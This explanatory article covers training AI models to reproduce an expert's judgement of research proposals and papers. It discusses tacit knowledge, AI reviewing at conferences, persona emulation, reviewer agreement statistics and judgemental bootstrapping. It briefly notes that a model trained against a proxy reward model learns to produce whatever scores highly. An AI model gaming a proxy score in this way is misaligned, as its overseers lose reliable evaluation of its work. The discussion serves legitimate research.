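# Training AI to reproduce an expert's judgement of research

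## Expert judgement of research and why people want to copy it

Training AI to reproduce an expert's judgement of research means building a model that gives the verdicts a chosen expert would give on work the expert has not yet seen. The work may be a grant proposal, a draft paper, an argument or a proposed experiment. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, where experienced judges are scarce and AI systems now write research proposals far faster than they can read them.

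In a typical case, a researcher with fifteen years in her field receives two proposals on the same question. Both are competent and cite the right literature, but within a few minutes she prefers the second. When a colleague asks why, she says the first will end up measuring the wrong thing, and she can point to a paragraph that bothered her. If he presses her, she soon has no more reasons to give but is still confident. He has much the same training, and he might have picked the first.

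Her verdict is an *evaluative judgement*, a decision about how good or promising a piece of work is when no rule or test settles the answer. When such a judgement concerns which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, researchers call it *research taste*. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) adds that the judgement has to come before anyone knows the outcome, and traces the idea to the mathematician Richard Hamming in 1986. The timing matters because almost anyone can tell a good experiment from a bad one once the results are in. The *Research Taste* page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry".

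People also use the phrase in a slightly different sense. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a model eight machine-learning tasks and measures how efficiently its own experiments bring it up to a human expert's score. Copying an expert means reproducing her verdicts, but a model could do well on *TasteVal* and still pick a different proposal than the researcher above did.

### Knowing more than one can tell

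An expert can be confident in a judgement that she cannot fully explain. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state *tacit knowledge*. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is that we can pick out a face we know among thousands but usually cannot say how. He thought science depended on tacit knowledge, and that a scientist senses that a problem is a good one before she can justify the feeling.

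Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, found the same thing at the laboratory bench. In the early 1970s he followed groups that were trying to build a new kind of laser, and he found that nobody managed it from written instructions alone. The groups that succeeded had spent time with people who had already built one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he divided the tacit into three kinds:

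- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but don't, because they keep it secret, or assume everybody knows it, or have never noticed that it matters.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the workings of a human body and brain. Riding a bicycle is the usual example: a physicist can write down the mechanics of balance, and the formula is no help to someone learning to ride.
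- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person picks it up by living in that community. Riding the same bicycle through city traffic takes this kind, because the right move depends on what drivers in that city expect.

A judge of research plausibly has all three. She may know that a popular dataset has bad labels and never have written it down, and a good interviewer could get that out of her in five minutes. Her flinch at a suspicious graph, after several thousand papers, is closer to the somatic kind. Her sense of what the field currently finds interesting, as opposed to merely correct, is collective, and it shifts every few years. The distinction matters for anyone who wants a copy, because the first kind calls for better questions and the others call for some way of learning that doesn't go through her explanations at all. (Collins himself thought the collective kind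 out of reach for machines that do not share our social life.)

### How a language model can act as a judge

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called *weights*, until the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next in an enormous amount of writing. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model like this will answer a question about almost any text, so you can give it a research proposal, ask how good the proposal is, and treat the answer as a judgement.

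The easiest way to steer the model's verdict is *prompting*, which changes the text the model reads and leaves its weights alone. The prompt may contain only a request, or it may add a *rubric* (written criteria with instructions for scoring each one) or *in-context examples* (sample cases with the expert's verdicts). The form of the question can also vary. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests two forms on AI safety proposals. In one, the model sees a pair of proposals and gives each a probability of being the better one. In the other, it scores each proposal alone, and the preference follows from the scores.

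Their human judges were in a situation close to the opening case. Experienced safety researchers scored proposals from one to five, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work at all, while others arose because one person had misread the proposal. A model trained on the unrevised scores will also learn from those misreadings.

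*Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on new examples, in this case pieces of work paired with the expert's verdicts. This changes the model's weights, so it keeps what it learned without taking up room in the prompt. Fine-tuning generally needs many more verdicts than prompting does, and they have to come from a busy expert. Either prompting or fine-tuning can produce an *emulator*, a model that gives the verdicts a particular judge would give.

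### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and alignment research

*Alignment research* aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and to check that they do. Alignment researchers have a particular reason to care about judgement, which rests on a distinction that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, drew in 2024. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a spectrum from *crisp* to *fuzzy* tasks. On crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on it. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria for success, and competent people may disagree on them. Working out what a paper's results imply and choosing between two proposals are both fuzzy tasks.

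Every field has fuzzy tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think alignment has more than most. A team trying to make models more capable can train a model, run it on a benchmark, change something and try again, and a bad idea shows up fairly soon as a score that doesn't improve. An alignment team wants to know whether a powerful model would do something harmful once people rely on it, but cannot safely deploy the model to find out. It has to use indirect evidence from behavioural tests, readings of the model's internals and experiments on weaker models, and somebody has to judge how far that evidence can be trusted.

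In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) argues that in any field, it is hard to judge whether a research idea is good by looking at the idea alone. In capabilities research, benchmark scores eventually provide an answer. In alignment, the most direct test may be a catastrophe, which he compares to learning that a drug has failed because the patient is dead.

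Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that a lot of alignment work looks like ordinary empirical science, which people have a decent record of evaluating. He worries about the conceptual part, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it, a method he considers comparatively weak. This is also the part where a field relies most on the few people whose thinking it trusts.

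### Why copy an expert

The most obvious reason to copy expert judgement of research is that few people have it. Even organisations that automate a lot of their work still leave this judgement to people. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment in which METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, looked at AI agents inside four leading laboratories. METR saw no sign that any of the four left the choice of research directions or the division of budgets to agents. Researchers at Anthropic who study automated alignment work report that human researcher time is still the bottleneck, even on problems that have public benchmarks, such as deception.

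Ordinary peer review shows the same shortage on a larger scale. AAAI, a major artificial intelligence conference, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, up from about 15,000 a year earlier. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that the organisers needed over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times the previous year's number, and that this kind of growth brings in less experienced reviewers. Some reviewers have started to hand part of the job to language models on their own initiative. ICML 2026, another large conference, barred some of its reviewers from using language models at all. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that, in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the respondents under that rule admitted to using one.

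Another reason to copy expert judgement is that AI can write more research proposals than experts have time to read. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI-written proposals with what human research communities went on to publish, used AI agents to write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need 15,000 hours, or more than seven working years. Most of the proposals would also disappoint her, since they fell well short of the human communities' taste. When experts compared a sample with real 2026 papers in a blind test, the AI proposals trailed most on expected success.

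The agents seem better at producing ideas than at picking among them. In October 2026, Kanke tested whether they could identify their own best ideas. Six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, which they ranked before a separate system tried to run them all. AI auditors then judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The agents' top choices beat a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they beat the experiment each agent had written down first. The auditors were language models, so the result is weak evidence of what a human expert would have chosen.

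When developers train a model by trial and error, they also need a score for each attempt. A single run can involve a very large number of attempts, too many for an expert to score.

Not everyone expects the shortage to be a serious problem. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) accepts that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste may become the bottleneck. But he notes that his field spends only a small fraction of its research time on taste-based decisions, and he expects that models could make up for poor taste by trying many things and filtering the findings. That approach still needs a way to do the filtering. He also suggests making training data aimed at research taste, which is close to what an emulator needs.

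### What a copy would be for

An emulator can rank submissions so that the expert reads the highest-ranked ones first. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in a later stage of automation the human researcher's role will resemble that of a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants, and a funding body with 90,000 applications needs a tool like this. The expert still has to keep sampling the low-ranked submissions to find good proposals that the emulator ranked too low.

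An emulator of an expert's judgement can also advise authors. A student could run a draft past an emulator of her supervisor and get the likely objections a week before their meeting. Mistakes do little harm here because the author can ignore a silly objection. The closest system that anyone has run at scale advised reviewers instead. It commented on over 20,000 reviews at the ICLR 2025 conference, and each reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comment (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*).

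The third use is scoring outputs in training, where the emulator stands in for the expert as a *proxy reward model*. This is the most demanding use, because nobody checks most of the scores and the model being trained learns to produce whatever scores highly.

### A general AI reviewer at a conference

The largest trial so far of AI reviewing on live submissions took place at AAAI-26. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. Biswas and colleagues built the system around a commercial language model that assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, then criticised and revised its own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The AI reviews did not include scores or recommendations, and they did not replace any human reviewers.

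The organisers then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points, was in spotting technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews were AI-generated, so these figures could be biased in either direction.

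The complaints are more informative about research taste than the averages. The most common negative theme in the written comments was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Biswas and colleagues found a similar weakness in a separate test. They planted 783 errors in published papers, and the system caught 76% of the correctness errors and 45% of the significance errors. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53% of the significance errors, but the system left some of them out of its final review.

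An emulator should give the verdict its judge would give, even when the judge is harsh, eccentric or wrong. If it copies a reviewer who distrusts benchmark papers, it should reject a benchmark paper that most of the committee would accept. The AAAI system had a different goal, even if an emulator could run on the same model. It had no particular person to match, and it did well if authors and committee members found its comments accurate and helpful. The AAAI figures can't show whether the system would agree with any single committee member, and since it gave no scores, there was no verdict to compare.

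### Proposals to emulate a particular person

The idea of copying named researchers dates back to at least early 2023, when a contributor to the forum LessWrong posted *Project "MIRI as a Service"*. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation known for theoretical work on alignment. The contributor first imagines uploading the minds of alignment researchers, with their consent, and running thousands of sped-up copies. Since nobody can do that, the contributor suggests a "poor-man's version", in which the best available language model is fine-tuned on everything a researcher has written, and the process is repeated whenever a better model comes out. Users could then ask the replica to find flaws in a research roadmap, or present their own "surprisingly simple solution to alignment" and ask how it might go wrong.

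The post's first prototype was more modest. It was a prompt telling ChatGPT to imagine itself the world's top alignment expert and listing what such an expert believes. The prompt describes a generic expert, so no individual could check it against herself. The fuller plan has a subtler problem, because a person's writings record only some of her judgements. The proposals she rejected within a few minutes mostly left no trace, and neither did the reasons she couldn't put into words. One commenter proposed a test, which the plan lacked. The emulation and the researcher would answer the same questions to show how far their answers differ, and the researcher would rate the model as a substitute for herself on several dimensions.

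The independent writer Gwern Branwen takes the idea further in his essay *Guardian Angels* (2025, revised 2026). He wants each person to have a model that emulates their personality, values and preferences, and that asks them whenever it is unsure. The user would spend their time deciding what is worth doing.

He doesn't think prompting is enough, for several reasons. The training that turns a raw model into a polite assistant reduces it to one generic character. By his account, GPT-3 in 2020 seemed to understand "Gwern" better than a far more capable model did in 2026, even though the newer model had access to millions more words of his writing. A prompt is also too short to hold everything relevant about a person. He argues that examples in a prompt mostly help a model locate something it learned earlier, so they do little for a person unlike anyone in its training data. Finally, a frozen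 model doesn't keep corrections from one session to the next.

Branwen's alternative is to keep training the model on its user as new text arrives, and to let it choose what to ask them. He guesses that the differences between people are not very complex, perhaps some thousands of bits, so a few well-chosen questions could reveal more than a large archive. If that is right, the 2023 plan was collecting the wrong data. His first prototype still starts from an archive, about a gigabyte of chat logs, essays and comments, because he already has one. He labels his confidence in the essay "possible".

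Branwen says there is no leaderboard for understanding what one person wants, and only that person can judge how well a model does. He would track, over months, how well the model predicts the user's words, how often she endorses its answers and how much she edits its drafts. The first two measures can conflict. Branwen hopes for output that makes the user think "that is what I would have said—but better", and she would endorse such an answer even though it failed to predict what she would have said.

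Most people also don't have a gigabyte of essays. *Screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user*, a reply to Branwen, proposes recording what a person does on screen instead. The test would be to replay a session the model has never seen, such as ten posts from a social media feed, and check whether the model can predict the person's choices among them.

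## Whose judgement is copied, and how a copy is scored

Testing an emulator means comparing its verdicts with a *target*, the verdicts that count as correct. In Branwen's plan, the target is one person's verdicts. Most of the evidence about research judgement comes from tests against other targets, because a busy expert rarely leaves enough verdicts to test against.

### Four possible targets

An emulator can be trained to match one expert's verdicts, a panel's consensus, a field's recorded decisions (such as what its journals published and its authors cited), or later outcomes (whether the work turned out to be right or useful). These targets can differ widely, although people often use one as a proxy for another.

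Suppose a funder receives ten proposals, one of which would check whether published tests for deception in AI models give the same results when the questions are reworded. An expert who has long distrusted those tests ranks it first. A panel of three ranks it fourth, because two members like it and the third finds it dull. The applicants do the work anyway, a conference rejects the paper, and it collects six citations in three years, which puts it ninth by the field's record. Then a laboratory finds that it has been relying on one of the fragile tests and stops using that test, so the proposal ranks second by usefulness. An emulator should therefore rank the proposal first if it copies the expert and ninth if it copies the field's record.

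Each target also has its own faults. Panels are poor at forecasting outcomes. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) quotes a literature review's description of peer review as "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". Later outcomes are closest to what a funder wants, but they take years to arrive and depend partly on luck.

A field's record has a different problem, which is that it leaves out good work that nobody did. *IdeaTaste* uses a community's later papers as its target, so a brilliant idea that the community overlooked counts as a miss. In the benchmark's blind expert review, the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so they were probably weak ideas rather than missed opportunities. However, expert reviewers may well overlook the same things as the rest of their field.

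### Three kinds of fidelity

An emulator can be faithful to an expert by giving the same verdicts, by reaching them for the same reasons, or by still giving the same verdicts on new kinds of cases. It can do one of these without the others.

An emulator fine-tuned on the expert's old reviews might recommend rejecting the rewording proposal, which she ranked first. Its report might open with her favourite complaint, that people test whatever is easy to test, and cite the paper she always cites. Her colleagues would recognise the voice, but the emulator would have copied her reasons for rejecting other proposals and applied them to one she would not reject.

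The opposite failure, matching the expert's verdicts without her reasons, is harder to notice. Suppose the expert has mostly favoured small, cheap projects because the expensive ones she saw happened to be badly designed. An emulator could predict nearly all her past verdicts from the budget alone, but it would fail on the first well-designed expensive proposal.

For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without picking the best ones. Then 425 people tried to find Dennett's answer among the five. The 25 experts on his work chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing and the 80% the researchers had expected.

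People who knew Dennett's work well mistook a machine's answer for his about half the time. They compared short written answers and judged which one he had written, but nobody scored whether the model reached his conclusions. Some of its answers were in his style but said things he would not endorse. The researchers caution that this was not a Turing test, in which an interrogator holds a conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. It also did not test judgement, since the model never had to evaluate anyone's work.

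*mimeo* (Kassis, 2026) tests the difference between voice and judgement more directly. Kassis's tool collects a named expert's public work and compiles it into a file that an AI agent reads before answering. He compared files for four experts with a one-line instruction to act as the expert, a profile that a model wrote from memory, and no file.

The voice was easy to copy. On short open questions, four AI judges tried to match each answer to one of the four names. For the compiled files, they were right between 63% and 92% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The profiles written from memory were at least as recognisable. When Kassis attached several pages of evidence to the same questions, the judges' accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points.

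His tests could not show whether a file gave the agent an expert's judgement. The agent found 94–97% of the problems he had planted in engineering tasks with or without a file, so an expert's file could hardly improve the result. Asking AI judges which answers "sound like the expert" did not settle the question either, because two of the four preferred answers that came from a model's stereotype of the person and the other two saw no difference. The two stereotyped personas, written without sources, also got between one and four positions wrong on 20 questions about obscure positions that the experts had documented, depending on the persona and the grader. The agent with no file made no such errors, because it declined to answer when it lacked the information.

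There is less evidence about whether models can copy an expert's reasons. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026), models resembled a scholar measurably more closely after reading that scholar's research history than after reading a random author's. Three senior PhD students then rated a sample of the output and classed at least 89% of it as imitation of behaviour, meaning it reproduced what the scholar does without the thinking behind it. The students agreed with one another only moderately, so judging whether a model has copied someone's reasons is itself imprecise.

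### How far reviewers agree

If qualified people often disagree about proposals, it matters a great deal which of them an emulator copies. The best-known measurements of this disagreement come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2021 its programme chairs secretly sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. About half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had run the process again.

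The conference had run a smaller version of the experiment in 2014, in which the committees disagreed on 26% of 166 papers, so the process had not become noticeably more arbitrary as the conference grew. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They agree with many commentators at the time that the committees did better than chance, but not by a very large margin.

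Some of the 2021 disagreement was over borderline papers. The rate falls to 16% if a borderline acceptance and a rejection count as consistent when the committee had marked the paper as one that could go either way. But the committees rarely agreed on the best papers. One chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or special mention and the other chose 25, with only three papers on both lists.

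Grant reviewers do no better. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders, starting from a set of 134,991. They measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores due to differences between the applications rather than to the reviewers or the circumstances. It was between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed about 15% more than panel members did, which the researchers had not expected.

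They explain the disagreement using three terms from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021). *Level noise* is a judge's steady harshness or leniency. *Pattern noise* is a judge's particular reaction to particular kinds of case, such as a reviewer who is always tough on qualitative studies. *Occasion noise* is the difference between what the same judge would say about the same case on different days. Level noise would be easy to copy, but removing it reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. An emulator of one expert should learn pattern noise, but it can't learn occasion noise, and a single reading of each application can't show which of the two produced a surprising score.

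Separating them requires asking the same reviewer twice. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers scored the same material on two occasions. The intraclass correlation between the two scorings averaged 0.52 for ordinary material, and between 0.31 and 0.47 for material that described a risky approach, a risky investigator or both. These correlations are higher than the Norwegian ones for agreement between different people, so reviewers probably do have something individual for an emulator to learn, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and scales differed. The correlations also mean that a good part of any one verdict would change on a second reading, and a larger part for risky research, where a funder may most want a trusted opinion.

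Some review processes are less noisy. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large EU grant scheme, found very high agreement between expert reviewers, perhaps partly because most of the proposals were strong and scored well. It also cites research on larger panels in which discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. A panel's consensus may therefore be a poor target for training, since it may reflect the views of whoever spoke most confidently.

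### Scoring against a person's own consistency

People contradict themselves, so it would be unfair to expect an emulator to match them perfectly. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured these contradictions by having 1,052 Americans complete the same surveys and experiments twice, two weeks apart. An AI interviewer also talked with each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

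On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the simulations gave the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time. Participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. *Normalised accuracy* is the emulator's agreement with a person divided by that person's agreement with themselves, here 68.85 / 81.25, or about 0.85.

A normalised accuracy of 0.85 is best judged against the scores of weaker methods. Random guessing would have scored about 0.33, and simulations that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71. The interview therefore added 14 points, and most of the rest came from what the model already knew about people with those characteristics.

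Later researchers called such simulations *digital twins* and tested them on less familiar questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset of more than 2,000 people who answered over 500 questions each. On a set of repeated tasks, people matched their own earlier answers 81.72% of the time, and twins made from their answers matched them about 88% as often. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and gave the same questions to their twins. They measured accuracy as closeness on the answer scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. For each question, they also measured the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones.

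| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to 500+ questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins look decent by accuracy alone, and those given 500 answers are barely more accurate than those given fourteen demographic facts. But the correlation, though weak at 0.197, shows that the answers did help the model distinguish one person from another.

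Park and colleagues have since revised their paper with a newer model and richer data. In the revised version, simulations based on both interviews and surveys matched the person's answers 73% of the time, and matched those of a generic simulation, given no information about the person, 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographics matched the generic simulation more often (75%) than the person (61%). So a model can learn something individual if it has enough of the right material. That material need not be collected for the purpose. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports results of a similar order for twins built from an existing German household survey. But what people said about themselves was a poor guide to what they did with money at stake. None of Park and colleagues' prompted simulations predicted choices in economic games more closely than the group average did.

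When a model imitates a research judge, the equivalent of the demographic baseline is a prompt that describes a generic expert in the same field. A stricter control gives the model examples from a different person. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) applies this control to people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. A model given examples from the evaluator it was imitating beat a plain AI judge in 50 of 64 settings for helpfulness and 43 of 64 for harmlessness. For most evaluators, it also beat a model given another evaluator's examples, with the clearest advantage at four to eight examples.

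### Working out the ceiling

Under simple assumptions, an emulator can score higher than the rate at which two people agree, though researchers often treat that rate as the *ceiling*, the best score an emulator can be expected to reach. In Baig and colleagues' benchmark of AI safety proposals, people agreed on which of two proposals was better 77% of the time, so under those assumptions an emulator could score above 77%.

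Suppose that every pair has an underlying right answer, that each of two judges finds it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², and also when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)², because with only two options two wrong judges must pick the same one. So:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77

The solution above one half is p ≈ 0.87. An emulator that always gave the underlying answer would therefore match each judge on 87% of pairs, ten percentage points more often than the judges match each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same effect in many simulations, especially when the human raters were noisy.

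The reasoning also applies to one person at two times. If an expert repeats 77% of her choices a month later, an emulator that knew her settled preferences could match 87% of them, and its normalised accuracy would be 1.13. A value of 1 means that the emulator predicts her as well as she predicts herself, so it isn't an upper limit. (Ratings on a scale, such as scores for arguments, need a version of the calculation that uses correlations.)

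The 87% figure assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If instead 54 of every 100 pairs were so lopsided that both judges always got them right, and the other 46 were coin tosses, the judges would agree on all 54 and on half of the 46, which is again 77. An emulator could then match a judge on at most 77 pairs on average, because it can't predict a coin toss. Real pairs lie somewhere between these extremes, so with independent errors the ceiling is between 77% and 87%.

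Shared errors change what the ceiling means. Two judges from the same field may both be too impressed by fluent writing, for example. If each judge is right with probability p and their errors have correlation r, they agree at a rate of 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). If agreement stays at 77%, each judge is right on only 79% of pairs when r is 0.3 and 64% when r is 0.5. When r is 0.54, each judge does no better than chance.

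The highest score an emulator can reach doesn't fall with the judges' accuracy, because the emulator can also learn the error they share. If the judges depart independently from their common leaning, an emulator that follows that leaning can still match each of them on 87% of pairs. With r at 0.5, it would be right on only about 69%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) contains a proof that a model's accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on its accuracy against the hidden correct answer. That guarantee cannot hold in a case like this one, where the model's score against people is higher than its accuracy against the correct answer.

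### Three ways to count a match

*Exact match* is the share of cases in which the emulator gives the same decision or score as the judge. It is easy to understand, but it misleads when one verdict is much more common than the others. At NeurIPS 2021 the two committees gave the same decision on 77% of the duplicated papers. Since the committees accepted just under 23%, an emulator that rejected everything would also have matched them on about 77%. On a five-point scale, exact match also counts a 4 as just as wrong as a 1 when the judge gave a 5.

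*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the emulator puts in the same order as the judge. Tossing a coin scores 50% however harsh the judge is, so an emulator can't score well just by rejecting everything. But the result depends heavily on which pairs the tester chooses, and even a weak emulator can score well if one proposal in most pairs is obviously better. The number of pairs can also exaggerate the amount of evidence, since fifty proposals make 1,225 pairs but the judge has still assessed only fifty proposals. And an emulator can put every pair in the right order and still recommend funding all fifty, even if the judge would fund only a few.

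*Rank correlation* compares two whole orderings and runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse). It ignores whether the copy is consistently harsher than the expert, which is fine for a tool that ranks proposals but would be a serious fault in one that has to accept or reject them. Like any correlation, it shrinks when the proposals are close in quality. Hesselberg and colleagues found this effect in their measure of reliability. The funder whose reviewers differed least in points also had the lowest reliability, 0.18, because its scores were bunched together and left little difference between applications to detect.

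A correlation score also depends on what is being correlated. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes the correlation across people on one question from the correlation across questions for one person. Peng and colleagues used the correlation across people, and Park and colleagues used the correlation across questions in their 2024 paper, which is one reason their results look so different. For research judgement, the correlation across questions measures how closely an emulator's ordering of many proposals matches one expert's. A generic emulator can do well on this, since some proposals are better by almost anyone's standards. The correlation across people measures how well emulators of ten experts reproduce which of the ten like a given proposal. To do well on this, the emulators have to capture how the experts differ.

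All three measures average over every application, but a funder cares mostly about the best ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application was good enough to fund for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. An emulator could get a good average score by recognising weak applications and still be nearly useless for choosing between strong ones. A tester can check for this by counting how many of the expert's top ten appear in the emulator's top ten.

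An emulator can also get a good average score from cases where any competent judge would agree with the expert. Kassis proposes testing on decisions where the expert's documented view differs from the model's default answer, using raters who know the expert's work. A generic judge would get those cases wrong, so a match there is much better evidence that the emulator has learned that expert's judgement.

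## Why a simple model of a judge can outperform the judge

A tester can score a model of an expert on how well it agrees with her and, once the outcomes of the cases are known, on whether it predicted them better than she did. Psychologists began making the second comparison in the 1960s with models far simpler than a language model, and the models were usually slightly more accurate than the experts.

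Researchers collected a judge's past decisions, fitted a formula that reproduced them from a few facts about each case, and then used the formula in the judge's place. This method is called *judgemental bootstrapping*. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated technique that resamples data.) Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes the fitting step as regressing an expert's forecasts on the information the expert used. Each fact about a case, such as a test score, is a *cue*. The regression gives each cue a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of the cues is as close as possible to the expert's own verdicts. The fitting doesn't use the true outcomes, so it can't detect the expert's mistakes.

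### Goldberg's clinicians

Goldberg (1970) remarked in *Man Versus Model of Man* that a clinician "has his days". When he is bored, tired or distracted, he gives different verdicts on identical cases, and this random variation can only lower his accuracy. A formula that captured his strategy without the variation might therefore be more accurate than he is.

Goldberg tested the idea on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics, covering 861 psychiatric patients clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had a profile of 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience to rate every patient from least to most psychotic using only the profile. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared how well the ratings and the formulas'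 predictions each correlated with the diagnoses.

The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula's scores. The gain was small, but 86% of the formulas beat the psychologist they modelled. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to one-seventh of the profiles and tested them on the rest, 79% still beat their psychologist. The effect varied by hospital, and in one of the seven samples the psychologists' correlation was about 0.07 higher.

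Averaging many people's ratings is another way to remove one person's noise. The average of all 29 ratings reached 0.35, which was better than the typical formula, and fitting a formula to the average did not improve it. But all 29 psychologists have to read every profile to produce that average, whereas a psychologist's formula, once fitted, can rate new profiles without the psychologist.

### The lens model equation

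Goldberg explained his result with an equation from the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which a person perceives the world only through cues, as if through a lens. The equation breaks a judge's accuracy into parts:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a, *achievement*, is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true outcomes.
- R_e, *environmental predictability*, is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for predicting them from the cues.
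- R_s, *consistency*, is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the best linear formula for predicting those verdicts from the same cues.
- G, *matching*, is the correlation between the outputs of these two formulas. It is high when the judge gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas miss, meaning the judge's departures from his own formula and the outcomes' departures from theirs.

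The equation follows from splitting both the verdicts and the outcomes into a part that a linear formula predicts from the cues and a remainder. Regression guarantees that a remainder has no correlation with any weighted sum of the cues, so neither remainder correlates with either predicted part. The correlation between the two predicted parts therefore contributes G R_e R_s to the judge's accuracy, and the correlation between the two remainders contributes the rest.

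Replacing the judge with the formula keeps the part of his judgements that the formula predicts and drops the rest. R_s becomes 1, the term with C disappears, and the formula's accuracy is G R_e.

The judge's remainder contains noise, such as the effect of a headache or of a very strong case he has just read. It also contains knowledge that the formula can't express, such as a fact nobody recorded or two cues that matter only in combination. C measures how far the remainder is knowledge rather than noise.

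Suppose a funder records four cues about each proposal, such as the budget and the team's publication record, and rates the usefulness of each project five years later. An expert has predicted that usefulness. Let R_e be 0.70, R_s be 0.75 and G be 0.95, so the cues are fairly informative and the expert weights them almost perfectly but isn't very consistent. Her formula scores

G R_e = 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665.

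The expert gets 0.665 × 0.75 ≈ 0.50 from the cues, and her remainder adds C × 0.714 × 0.661, or about 0.47 C. If C is 0.05, her accuracy is 0.52, well below the formula's 0.665. If C is 0.50, because she notices much that the four cues leave out, her accuracy is 0.73 and replacing her would be a mistake. The two are equally accurate when 0.47 C equals the 0.166 she loses through inconsistency, at about C = 0.35.

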